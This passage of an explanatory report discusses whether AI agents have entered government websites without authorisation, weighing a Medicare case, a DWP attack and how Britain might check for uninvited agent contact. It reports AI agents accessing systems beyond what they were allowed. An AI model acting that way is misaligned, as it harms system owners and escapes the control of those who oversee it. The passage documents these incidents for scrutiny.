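The Medicare example fits the narrowest reading best, but the DWP attack does not fit it if somebody meant to cause harm, as McFadden believes. He could be wrong, because an unauthorised agent can look like a human attacker to the people whose server it enters. But human attackers are far more common, and he has presumably seen evidence that the public has not.

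An uninvited agent could have got into another British system without the owner knowing. The government websites that developers' agents are known to have visited uninvited were Australian and American, but that list is probably incomplete because developers have not always named the organisations involved.

British ministers could ask the largest AI developers to search their records for unauthorised contact with addresses ending in "gov.uk", as Anthropic did for Australian government systems. If no developer found any, that would be fairly good evidence that their own tests had caused none, but it would not be evidence about agents that other people run.

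A breach since the speech may also not have come to light yet. If an agent had entered a British government website on the day Narayan spoke, and the news had taken twelve weeks to arrive, as in the Medicare case, the government would not hear about it until the first days of January 2027.
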